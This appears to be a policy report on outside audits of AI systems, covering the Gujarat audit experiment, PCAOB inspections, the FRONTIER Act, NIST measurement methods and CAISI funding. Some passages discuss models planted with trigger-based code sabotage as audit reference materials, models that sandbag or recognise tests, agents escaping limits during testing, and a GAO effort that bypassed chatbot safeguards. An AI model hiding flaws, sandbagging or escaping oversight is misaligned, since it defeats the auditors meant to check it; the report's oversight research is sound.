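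Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, many of them with readings just below it. Under the new system, that rate fell by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new incentives, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the plants under the new system was also 0.21 standard deviations lower. The most polluting plants made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. If nobody had acted on the reports, better auditing would have given the plants little reason to change.

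The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, a well-paid auditor could take a bribe on top of the fee, and an auditor who wasn't randomly assigned would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Other evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy payments helped, but the researchers did not test them separately.

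Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An especially important difference with AI is that a second auditor who repeats a test may miss the same hidden flaw as the first, whereas a second team that measures the smoke from the same chimney ten days later can get a good estimate of the truth. Backchecks could still reveal whether an AI auditor ran the tests it claimed to and reported the results honestly, but not whether those tests detect flaws.

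### What inspections of financial audits measure

Financial audits are harder to recheck than pollution readings, so the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects how auditors do their work. Congress created the board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors select some of the audits a firm has performed and review the evidence behind them. Part I.A of the inspection report covers the most serious findings, which concern audits where the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

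The proportion of inspected audits with such findings at the four largest firms, the Big Four, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). In 2025, the rate was 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

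A deficient audit can still reach the right conclusion. An auditor might approve a revenue figure after checking too few invoices, and the figure might still be right. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) explains that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts contain a serious error, unless inspectors identified an incorrect audit opinion. An auditor can also follow every standard and miss a clever fraud. A deficiency rate of 8% therefore does not mean that 8% of audits were wrong or that 92% were right. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, also warns against treating inspection findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

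Changes in the deficiency rate can also be hard to interpret. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 64 Ernst & Young audits in 2024 but only three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability of such a fall by chance at 1 in 6,000. Something must have changed, but the published rates don't show whether it was the audits, the inspection methods or the regulator's attitude. The PCAOB had new leadership and a smaller budget by then, amid pressure from the Trump administration to reduce regulation, as Ellis (2026) notes in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*.

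Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could quickly catch an auditor who skipped interviews or copied the company's results. But inspectors need a standard to judge auditors by, and accountants have had far longer to develop theirs. If the accepted method for finding hidden flaws in AI rarely worked, an auditor could pass inspection by following it perfectly.

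### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would create two kinds of outside review. In the text of 22 July 2026, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer's size determines which reviews it needs:

- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would need an annual compliance audit.
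- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the compliance audit under Section 4(c), an auditor would check whether the developer had substantially followed that framework, explain any important departures from it, and examine the developer's internal controls. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. A developer could also pass by following a weak framework.

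IVOs would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. Under section 5, the developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the review would include models the developer uses only internally. The IVO would report to the developer and the government simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the findings first. The IVO would have seven days to report new information that invalidated an earlier favourable finding, and at most 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

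Under section 3 of the bill, an applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, metrics and other methods. Before granting the licence, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk includes events such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

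The Under Secretary would need evidence about the methods to justify this finding. For example, if an applicant proposes to search for hidden flaws with an automated auditor, whether that is adequate depends on how many flaws the auditor misses, whether models recognise its tests, and how well its results predict harm after release. The Under Secretary cannot determine these things from the applicant's qualifications. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, but they would need the same evidence, and the bill does not specify what evidence would be sufficient.

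A strict Under Secretary might therefore be unable to license anyone. Developers' duty to hire an IVO would then never begin, because it starts a year after the first licence goes to an IVO that can take on a client. A lenient Under Secretary could license organisations whose methods nobody has tested, and the public might assume the government had confirmed that those methods work.

The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence on grounds including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence, and new technology that makes the IVO's methods obsolete. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short of the required standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to make adequate corrections. This would penalise missed flaws, but only after someone discovered them, which could take years for a rare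 danger. None of the listed grounds concerns false alarms, so an IVO could protect its licence by reporting every faint suspicion, although developers might then hire a less cautious competitor.

The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct, so an IVO that was merely careless would not have to pay. This could encourage qualified organisations to enter a risky business, but it removes one of the usual penalties for poor work.

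One provision would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which could serve as a backcheck. In Gujarat, however, the engineers checked a random 20% of readings, and auditors knew the probability in advance. Discretionary checks would probably deter careless work less, particularly if the Under Secretary rarely ordered them.

### State, European and voluntary alternatives

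State legislators are also pursuing audits, through Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. That could encourage developers to seek outside review, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A public register would make auditors easier to hold responsible, though it would not show whether their methods work.

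An audit of legal compliance can cover only the risks the law addresses. Brundage and colleagues found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither law covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fully covers the first three risks and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence. It also asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). But signing the code is voluntary, and signatories need an outside evaluation only if they can find a qualified evaluator.

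The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A signatory could replace an auditor that criticized it without breaking any law, although doing so might damage its reputation.

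The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a system much closer to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that chose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would no longer have to please a developer to win its business.

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor |
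|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Certification, with little oversight |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central fund | Repeat measurements at 20% of sites |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | Conflict-of-interest rules and a published report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed organisations | Not specified; the government would write funding and conflict-of-interest rules | Licensing and discretionary repeat assessments |
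| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | A pool of industry fees | Accreditation and government oversight |

The Gujarat results support neutral assignment and pooled payment only in combination with repeat measurements and pay for accuracy, so a clearinghouse without those last two might achieve much less. Participation would also be optional, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law made an audit hard to avoid.

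A federal body might not be independent either. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to political influence, and it wants private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight. But politicians could still pressure a clearinghouse that accredited and assigned those auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would instead have an independent non-profit manage the pooled money, with advice from industry and civil society. That would distance the fund from the government, but the non-profit might depend more on the goodwill of the companies that pay into it.

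### Cost, confidentiality and false assurance

Audits are expensive, but the expense is a small burden for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. A developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years could pay for a $1 million audit every year with 0.3% of that sum. The cost of the same audit could stop a start-up from launching a product, which is an argument for limiting the requirement to large developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. The number of qualified auditors also can't be increased quickly, even with more money, and a sudden requirement for many audits could encourage auditors to rush them.

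Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the access that makes an audit informative also gives more people a chance to leak or steal valuable information. If two competitors share an auditor, one company's secrets might reach the other. Companies already manage similar risks during mergers, when a separate team examines confidential documents in a controlled setting. AI auditors could work on company premises or use monitored computers. Newer software lets an auditor test a model without the developer seeing the questions or the auditor copying the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this approach, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

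Security precautions can weaken an audit. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict a compliance auditor's note-taking and copying, but another auditor may need those notes to check the work. For IVOs, the bill requires security measures to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and both the IVO and the developer must keep the supporting materials for at least five years. The IVO must also disclose any important limits on its access. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, because otherwise the company could improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

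The most serious objection is that a bad audit may be worse than none, because people who trust it may take fewer precautions. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", in which the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues would require each report to state its assurance level, exclusions and assumptions, and would have the result expire when the company changes its systems. This would help careful readers, but a customer may see only the word "audited" in an advertisement.

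Auditors could reduce the risk of false assurance by printing a method's known error rates beside the verdict, or stating that nobody has measured them. An insurer could then treat a clean result from an untested method as weak evidence and charge the developer more. Refusing to have audits would be less useful, because companies would still publish their own favourable results and the risk of false assurance would remain.

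## What NIST does to make measurements reliable, and how far it carries over to AI

An auditor can report an error rate with a verdict only if someone has measured that rate. In many other fields, national measurement institutes help laboratories measure how accurate their methods are. NIST has done this work in the United States since 1901, when Congress founded it as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST is not a regulator, so while a laboratory might use its methods to measure the lead in drinking water, another agency sets the limit on lead.

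NIST specializes in metrology, the science of how to define, calibrate and compare measurements and state their uncertainty. Some of its tools suit AI testing well, but others depend on conditions that AI models do not meet.

### The tools of a standards body

Two laboratories can compare results only if they agree on what they are measuring. Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so any well-equipped laboratory can reproduce it without comparing against a metal bar in Paris. Newer fields must agree on terms before they can agree on units. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems, especially agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. A shared vocabulary would help two red teams check whether they tried the same kind of attack, although they could still disagree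 about whether it succeeded.

A reference material is a substance whose properties NIST has already measured carefully. For example, NIST sells small jars of peanut butter with a certificate that lists how much of various nutrients it contains. A food laboratory analyses the peanut butter with its own method and compares the result with the certificate. If the two differ by more than their uncertainties allow, the laboratory knows it has a problem before it analyses a product with unknown contents.

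Comparisons between laboratories can reveal errors that no single laboratory would notice. Since 2019 scientists have defined the kilogram through a constant of nature, and several national laboratories use that definition to measure the mass of physical objects. Some balance a weight against an electromagnetic force, while others count the atoms in a silicon sphere. Their results have not agreed closely enough for each laboratory to rely on its own result, so since 2021 they have used a consensus value.

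A measurement also needs a stated uncertainty that covers more than the scatter between repeated readings. NIST's guidelines tell laboratories to estimate every important source of error, by statistics where possible and by other evidence where not. If the sources are independent, the laboratory combines them and usually doubles the result:

combined uncertainty u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

reported uncertainty = 2u

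For the hypothetical refusal test, the choice of 500 questions contributes 0.88 percentage points of uncertainty. If differences between graders contribute 1 point and differences between system prompts contribute 1.5, the combined uncertainty is 2 points, and the tester would report 96% plus or minus 4. Sampling error alone gave a margin of 1.7 points. NIST's AI 800-3 mostly addresses the statistical part, and testers have to find the rest by experiment.

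An honest statement of uncertainty sometimes rules out a comparison. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not be used to compare the four platforms.

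Finally, NIST accredits testing laboratories. Its assessors check a laboratory's staff, equipment, records and methods against an international standard. For example, US schools that test building materials for asbestos must use an accredited laboratory. To keep its accreditation, the laboratory must also analyse samples whose asbestos content only the test's organisers know, so it could fail for poor analysis even if its records are excellent.

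### Face recognition, the closest precedent

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, which shows how these tools can work for a fast-changing computer technology. Since 2017, NIST has accepted new versions from developers on a continuing basis. It runs the software on its own computers with photographs that the developers never see, so they cannot train their software on the test images or tune it to them.

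In the simplest test, a program compares two photographs and gives a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold T, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can make two kinds of error:

false match rate = pairs of different people scoring T or more / all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = pairs of the same person scoring below T / all pairs of the same person

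A higher threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. A developer could make either error rate look good by choosing the threshold that suits it, much as a red team can raise its attack success rate by making more attempts. NIST prevents this by setting each program's threshold to produce the same false match rate, such as 1 in 100,000, and comparing the false non-match rates.

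NIST publishes the results under the developers' names and updates them as new software arrives, so buyers can compare products and anyone can follow the technology over time. In NIST's tests of programs that search a large collection of photographs for one person, the best software missed the match in about 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

The best-known results are in a December 2019 report on demographic differences by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST. They tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police bookings, border crossings, and applications for visas and immigration benefits.

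False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. At a factor of 100, a program that wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs in one group wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 in another. In the visa and immigration images, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In the US police photographs, the rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

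The pattern varied by program. Several programs from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training images matters, although the study did not test this explanation. Some of the most accurate search programs had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. A buyer therefore needs the results for the particular program, because an industry average could be badly wrong for it.

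NIST could measure all of this because government records identified the people in the photographs, so it knew whether two images showed the same person before it ran any software. Records contain occasional mistakes, but those mistakes do not depend on what a program outputs, and nobody had to judge whether an answer was good. The demographic categories were less certain because some records did not include race, and the researchers used country of birth instead.

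NIST measured specific errors and left others to decide which error rates were acceptable for unlocking a phone or identifying a suspect, so it did not have to define a "safe" or "fair" program. But a program that does well in tests with posed, well-lit photographs may do much worse with a blurred image from a security camera.

### Shared tests for newer AI systems

NIST has tried to extend this approach to language models. In 2024 it announced ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Like the older evaluations, ARIA is open to outside researchers and uses NIST's common tasks, data and metrics, but it also considers what happens when people use a system.

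The pilot covered three kinds of application: one that discusses television programmes without revealing their plots, one that plans meals and one that gives travel advice. NIST tested each kind in three ways. In model testing, it checked whether an application did what it was meant to do. In red-teaming, testers tried to make the application fail, and in field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life. NIST deliberately chose subjects where no one would be hurt if an attack succeeded. Keeping a plot twist secret, for example, resembles protecting confidential information.

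The pilot mainly produced a scoring method, NIST's Contextual Robustness Index, which combines reviewers' labels on the conversations with the testers' accounts of their experience. The index captures problems that an answer key would miss, such as travel advice that is accurate but useless to the person who asked. But it doesn't have firm right answers, as a face recognition test does, and someone must decide how much each part should count. The pilot showed that NIST could run this kind of test, but it did not follow the applications into ordinary use, so it did not show that a poor score predicts harm.

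In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which is closer to the face recognition tests. Organisations can volunteer data or models, and NIST runs the models on data their developers have not seen, using common scoring rules. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). In the first of four planned phases, NIST will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders.

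None of the three tasks tests for sabotage, sandbagging or dangerous help, so the program provides little evidence about AI safety so far. It could still provide useful infrastructure for safety tests. The most advanced models usually run on their developers' computers, so if NIST sends hidden questions to such a model, the developer may be able to see them. This was not a problem with face recognition software, which developers handed over to NIST. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the NIST AI center began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026 on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

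NIST also convenes outside experts through its AI Consortium. The consortium's Task Group 8 brings together organisations that build or test highly capable agents to discuss how to monitor and contain them (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). Its members commented on ten voluntary practices for handling agents that escape their limits during training or testing. NIST published the practices with two security agencies in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include confirming that an incident is contained before agents resume work. A consortium can help its members agree on sensible procedures, but their agreement doesn't show that the procedures work. Someone would still have to test them, for example by staging incidents and recording how many the monitors catch.

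### DualChem

The center's most direct recent contribution to safety testing is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the company Scale AI. The government chose the subject, and Scale released the benchmark in October 2026 under a research agreement announced in February 2025.

DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks often contained openly harmful requests, but these questions could have either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a process for making a useful material might also work for a dangerous one. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

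Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best models answered about 67% correctly. With 600 independent questions, a score of 67% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the test can distinguish a strong model from an average one but not two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified possible harmful uses for a question, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

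The two sets of results rest on different kinds of evidence. A chemist can check whether an answer about a reaction is correct, much as a tester can check a record to see whether two photographs show the same person. Deciding whether the model should have answered requires a judgement about risk and benefit, and qualified people may disagree. A comparison of a model's danger ratings with those of several experts would be more informative if it also reported how much the experts disagreed with one another. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the model departs from a consensus or from one side of a dispute.

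DualChem also does not directly measure uplift, meaning how much a model could help a novice, which Scale's researchers wanted to study. A model may answer correctly and still give a novice little practical help, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The benchmark would be more useful if researchers compared its scores with the results of such trials.

Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. This is a good reason for NIST to hold the questions and have another laboratory repeat the scoring, although it does not mean that the test is biased.

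### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The center began under President Biden in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST held a workshop that month to plan the institute's research and a supporting consortium. The priorities soon began to shift. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalls that organisers proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.

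On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission put more emphasis on national security and competition with other countries. It was also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government, whereas the institute's mission had included working with universities and civil society.

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In May the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the Commerce Department soon removed a description of them from its website.

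In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said the center was still testing models internally. In September the center received its present name, CAISSI.

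By November the center still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had described a plan to move three senior officials there, citing The Information. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, so the exact arrangement is unclear.

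Critics told the Associated Press that the change could let politicians alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, because a test result is more likely to affect a decision if senior officials read it, but outsiders have less reason to trust the result if those officials can block its publication.

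The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, though it still publishes guidance. It helped write the October practices on AI incidents, and on 24 November NIST released the center's draft guide to uplift tests. The halt has mainly affected reports on how particular models performed. The public therefore cannot see whether the center's own tests follow its guidance or how their results compare with a developer's. The face recognition program was useful in large part because it repeatedly published results.

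Outsiders have also struggled to learn how the government's wider testing system works. The White House cyber office declined in November to produce key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A non-profit had requested them under freedom of information law, sued, and reached an agreement with the government in September. Testers can often publish error rates and the rules for acting on a result without publishing the questions, though there may be good reasons to keep some details of a weapons test secret.

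### Planted-flaw models as reference materials

Models with planted flaws, which researchers use in auditing games, could serve as reference materials like NIST's peanut butter. A certificate might state that a model sabotages code in 30% of tasks, plus or minus 2 percentage points, when the user mentions a certain client, and in fewer than 0.1% of other tasks. It would list the harness and settings used to measure those rates. NIST could send auditors this model and one without the flaw, without saying which was which, then calculate the auditors' detection and false alarm rates. Unlike peanut butter, model files don't spoil, and every copy can be identical.

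NIST would know the right answers because it had planted the flaws, which removes the biggest obstacle to applying the face recognition approach. For the certificate, NIST would still have to confirm that the planted flaw was present, that the sound model did not share it, and that the training had not accidentally introduced another flaw.

Each auditor could use a reference model only once, whereas a chemist can use the same reference peanut butter repeatedly. NIST would therefore need a large, secret supply of these models, renewed regularly and covering many more behaviours than the 14 in AuditBench.

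Medical laboratories call a reference material commutable if measurement methods respond to it as they do to real samples. Blood serum frozen or processed by a manufacturer may test normal on one instrument and abnormal on another, even when both instruments agree on fresh blood from patients. Similarly, audit methods may respond differently to planted flaws than to real ones.

Medical laboratories check commutability by measuring reference materials and patients' samples with several methods. AI researchers could similarly test several auditing tools on planted flaws and on flaws that people discovered in older models after release. If one auditing tool is better than another at finding the planted flaws but worse at finding the natural ones, the planted flaws are a poor guide for choosing tools.

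### Comparing laboratories with the same model

Shared copies of a model would let NIST measure how much results depend on who does the testing. Measurement scientists separate the variation within a laboratory, which appears when it repeats a test, from the variation between laboratories:

s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

Here s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R combines the two. Two results from different laboratories should differ by more than about 2.8 × s_R only 5% of the time.

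Suppose several laboratories put the same 500 requests to identical copies of a model. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each laboratory and 3 points between laboratories. The combined standard deviation is about 3.0 points, so a gap of 8 points between two laboratories would not be unusual. A regulator comparing one model tested in London with another tested in Washington would need to know how much results vary between laboratories before calling one model safer.

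Open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download, are the easiest to share. Even so, two copies of the same model may behave differently if their hosts use different software or numerical precision. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a February 2026 notice in which NIST looked for companies that could quickly host such models for the center and provide accurate, validated answers from them. Before comparing laboratories, NIST could run a fixed set of prompts on every host to check that the copies behave alike. A company's private model is harder to share because it could be stolen.

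Laboratories could agree closely and still all miss the same flaw. Agreement in the kilogram comparisons is more convincing because the laboratories use very different experiments. AI laboratories could also use different methods, such as talking to the model, retraining it and examining its internal activity. Testing these methods on models with planted flaws could show whether they agree on the correct answer.

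### Models that change and react

New AI models appear so often that a slow standards process could certify systems that nobody uses any more. Face recognition software also changed quickly, but NIST could keep testing it because the task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, stayed the same. An AI safety test, however, can become obsolete when a new model recognises the questions or gains an ability that the test does not cover.

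NIST could respond by planting a similar set of flaws in each new generation of models and measuring whether auditors find fewer of them. A falling detection rate would suggest that auditing methods were not keeping up with the models. Developers would have to let NIST, or someone it trusts, retrain their latest models, which an agreement to test a model does not necessarily permit.

A more basic difference is that a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to. A face recognition program in a NIST test would probably do so only if a developer had designed it to. Even if auditors catch every reference model that sandbags, the next model might hide its abilities in a way that none of them did.

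Safety also has no agreed unit comparable to the kilogram for mass, so a model's flattery and its help with a cyberattack can't be measured on the same scale. Face recognition had no unit of fairness, but NIST still produced error rates that changed how people discussed the technology. NIST's AI center could similarly report how often a model gives working instructions for a harmful task under stated conditions, or how many planted flaws an auditor finds, and let others decide what level is acceptable.

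Accreditation has to come after most of this work. NIST could already check whether an AI testing laboratory keeps proper records, protects its test questions and verifies its test harness. To check whether the laboratory can find a hidden flaw, NIST would need secret reference models, equivalent to the asbestos samples. It would need enough of them to test every laboratory and to retest each one after its methods or the models change.

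## The case for and against funding NIST to study AI testing and auditing

Reference models, blind trials and comparisons between laboratories cost money. Several proposals in Congress would give NIST's AI center more funding, but mostly for the center as a whole. H.R. 9363, which would write the center into law, sets aside no money for studying whether safety tests and audits work. Anyone who wants NIST to do that research therefore has to argue for a larger budget and for reserving part of it for this purpose.

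### What the proposals would fund

The bill's June 2026 text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The center would evaluate American and foreign models, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and work on defences against attacks such as jailbreaks. It would also help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, including some for testing AI.

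The bill requires "a program of measurement research" whose stated purpose is to understand and benchmark what AI systems can and cannot do over time. The requirement is part of a provision on deciding which systems the center should cover. A director could satisfy it by running existing benchmarks on each new model. The director could also study how accurate those benchmarks are, but the bill does not require this.

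The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to risk the bill's progress.

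Transformer gives a different account, based on two unnamed sources. They said a procedural rule blocked amendments to raise the funding before anyone could formally introduce them, because a bill cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the center was $20 million, and the figure stayed at that level in both accounts.

Obernolte has also worked with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for the center and move it from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department, where it would license independent verification organizations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Transformer reported in the summer that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

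Obernolte had not given up by late November. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill it describes would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the same amount as in the draft.

| Proposal | Money for the center | Main purpose | Progress |
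|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 spending law | Up to $10 million | AI research, standards and testing | In force, then extended by a stopgap law |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Testing models, supporting standards, measurement research | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | The same as H.R. 9363 | Obernolte withdrew it |
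| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million a year | The center's present work, plus licensing of private verifiers | Obernolte still hoped in November to pass an AI bill with this amount |

Two Senate bills from the previous Congress had related aims, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have written the center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, into law. The TEST AI Act would have had NIST and the Energy Department set up testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems. Researchers could use a testbed to compare auditing methods as well as models, but someone would have to choose to do so.

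### Authorised money and money to spend

H.R. 9363 would authorise funding for NIST but not provide it. An authorisation allows Congress to fund a program and usually suggests how much. Congress provides the money through a separate appropriation, and it can appropriate less than the suggested amount or nothing at all.

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. It also provided up to $10 million to expand NIST's AI work through the center. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

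The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. Transformer counts this as $5 million a year, which brings its figure for the center's current funding to about $15 million. It estimates that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, which relays an Associated Press report, compares the center's basic $10 million with a British budget about eight times as large. If Transformer's comparison includes the loan, both imply that the UK institute has $80 million to $90 million a year.

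Congress had not settled the center's budget for fiscal 2027 by early December, although the fiscal year began on 1 October. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill 32 to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programs, not counting local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, but neither total shows how much the center would get.

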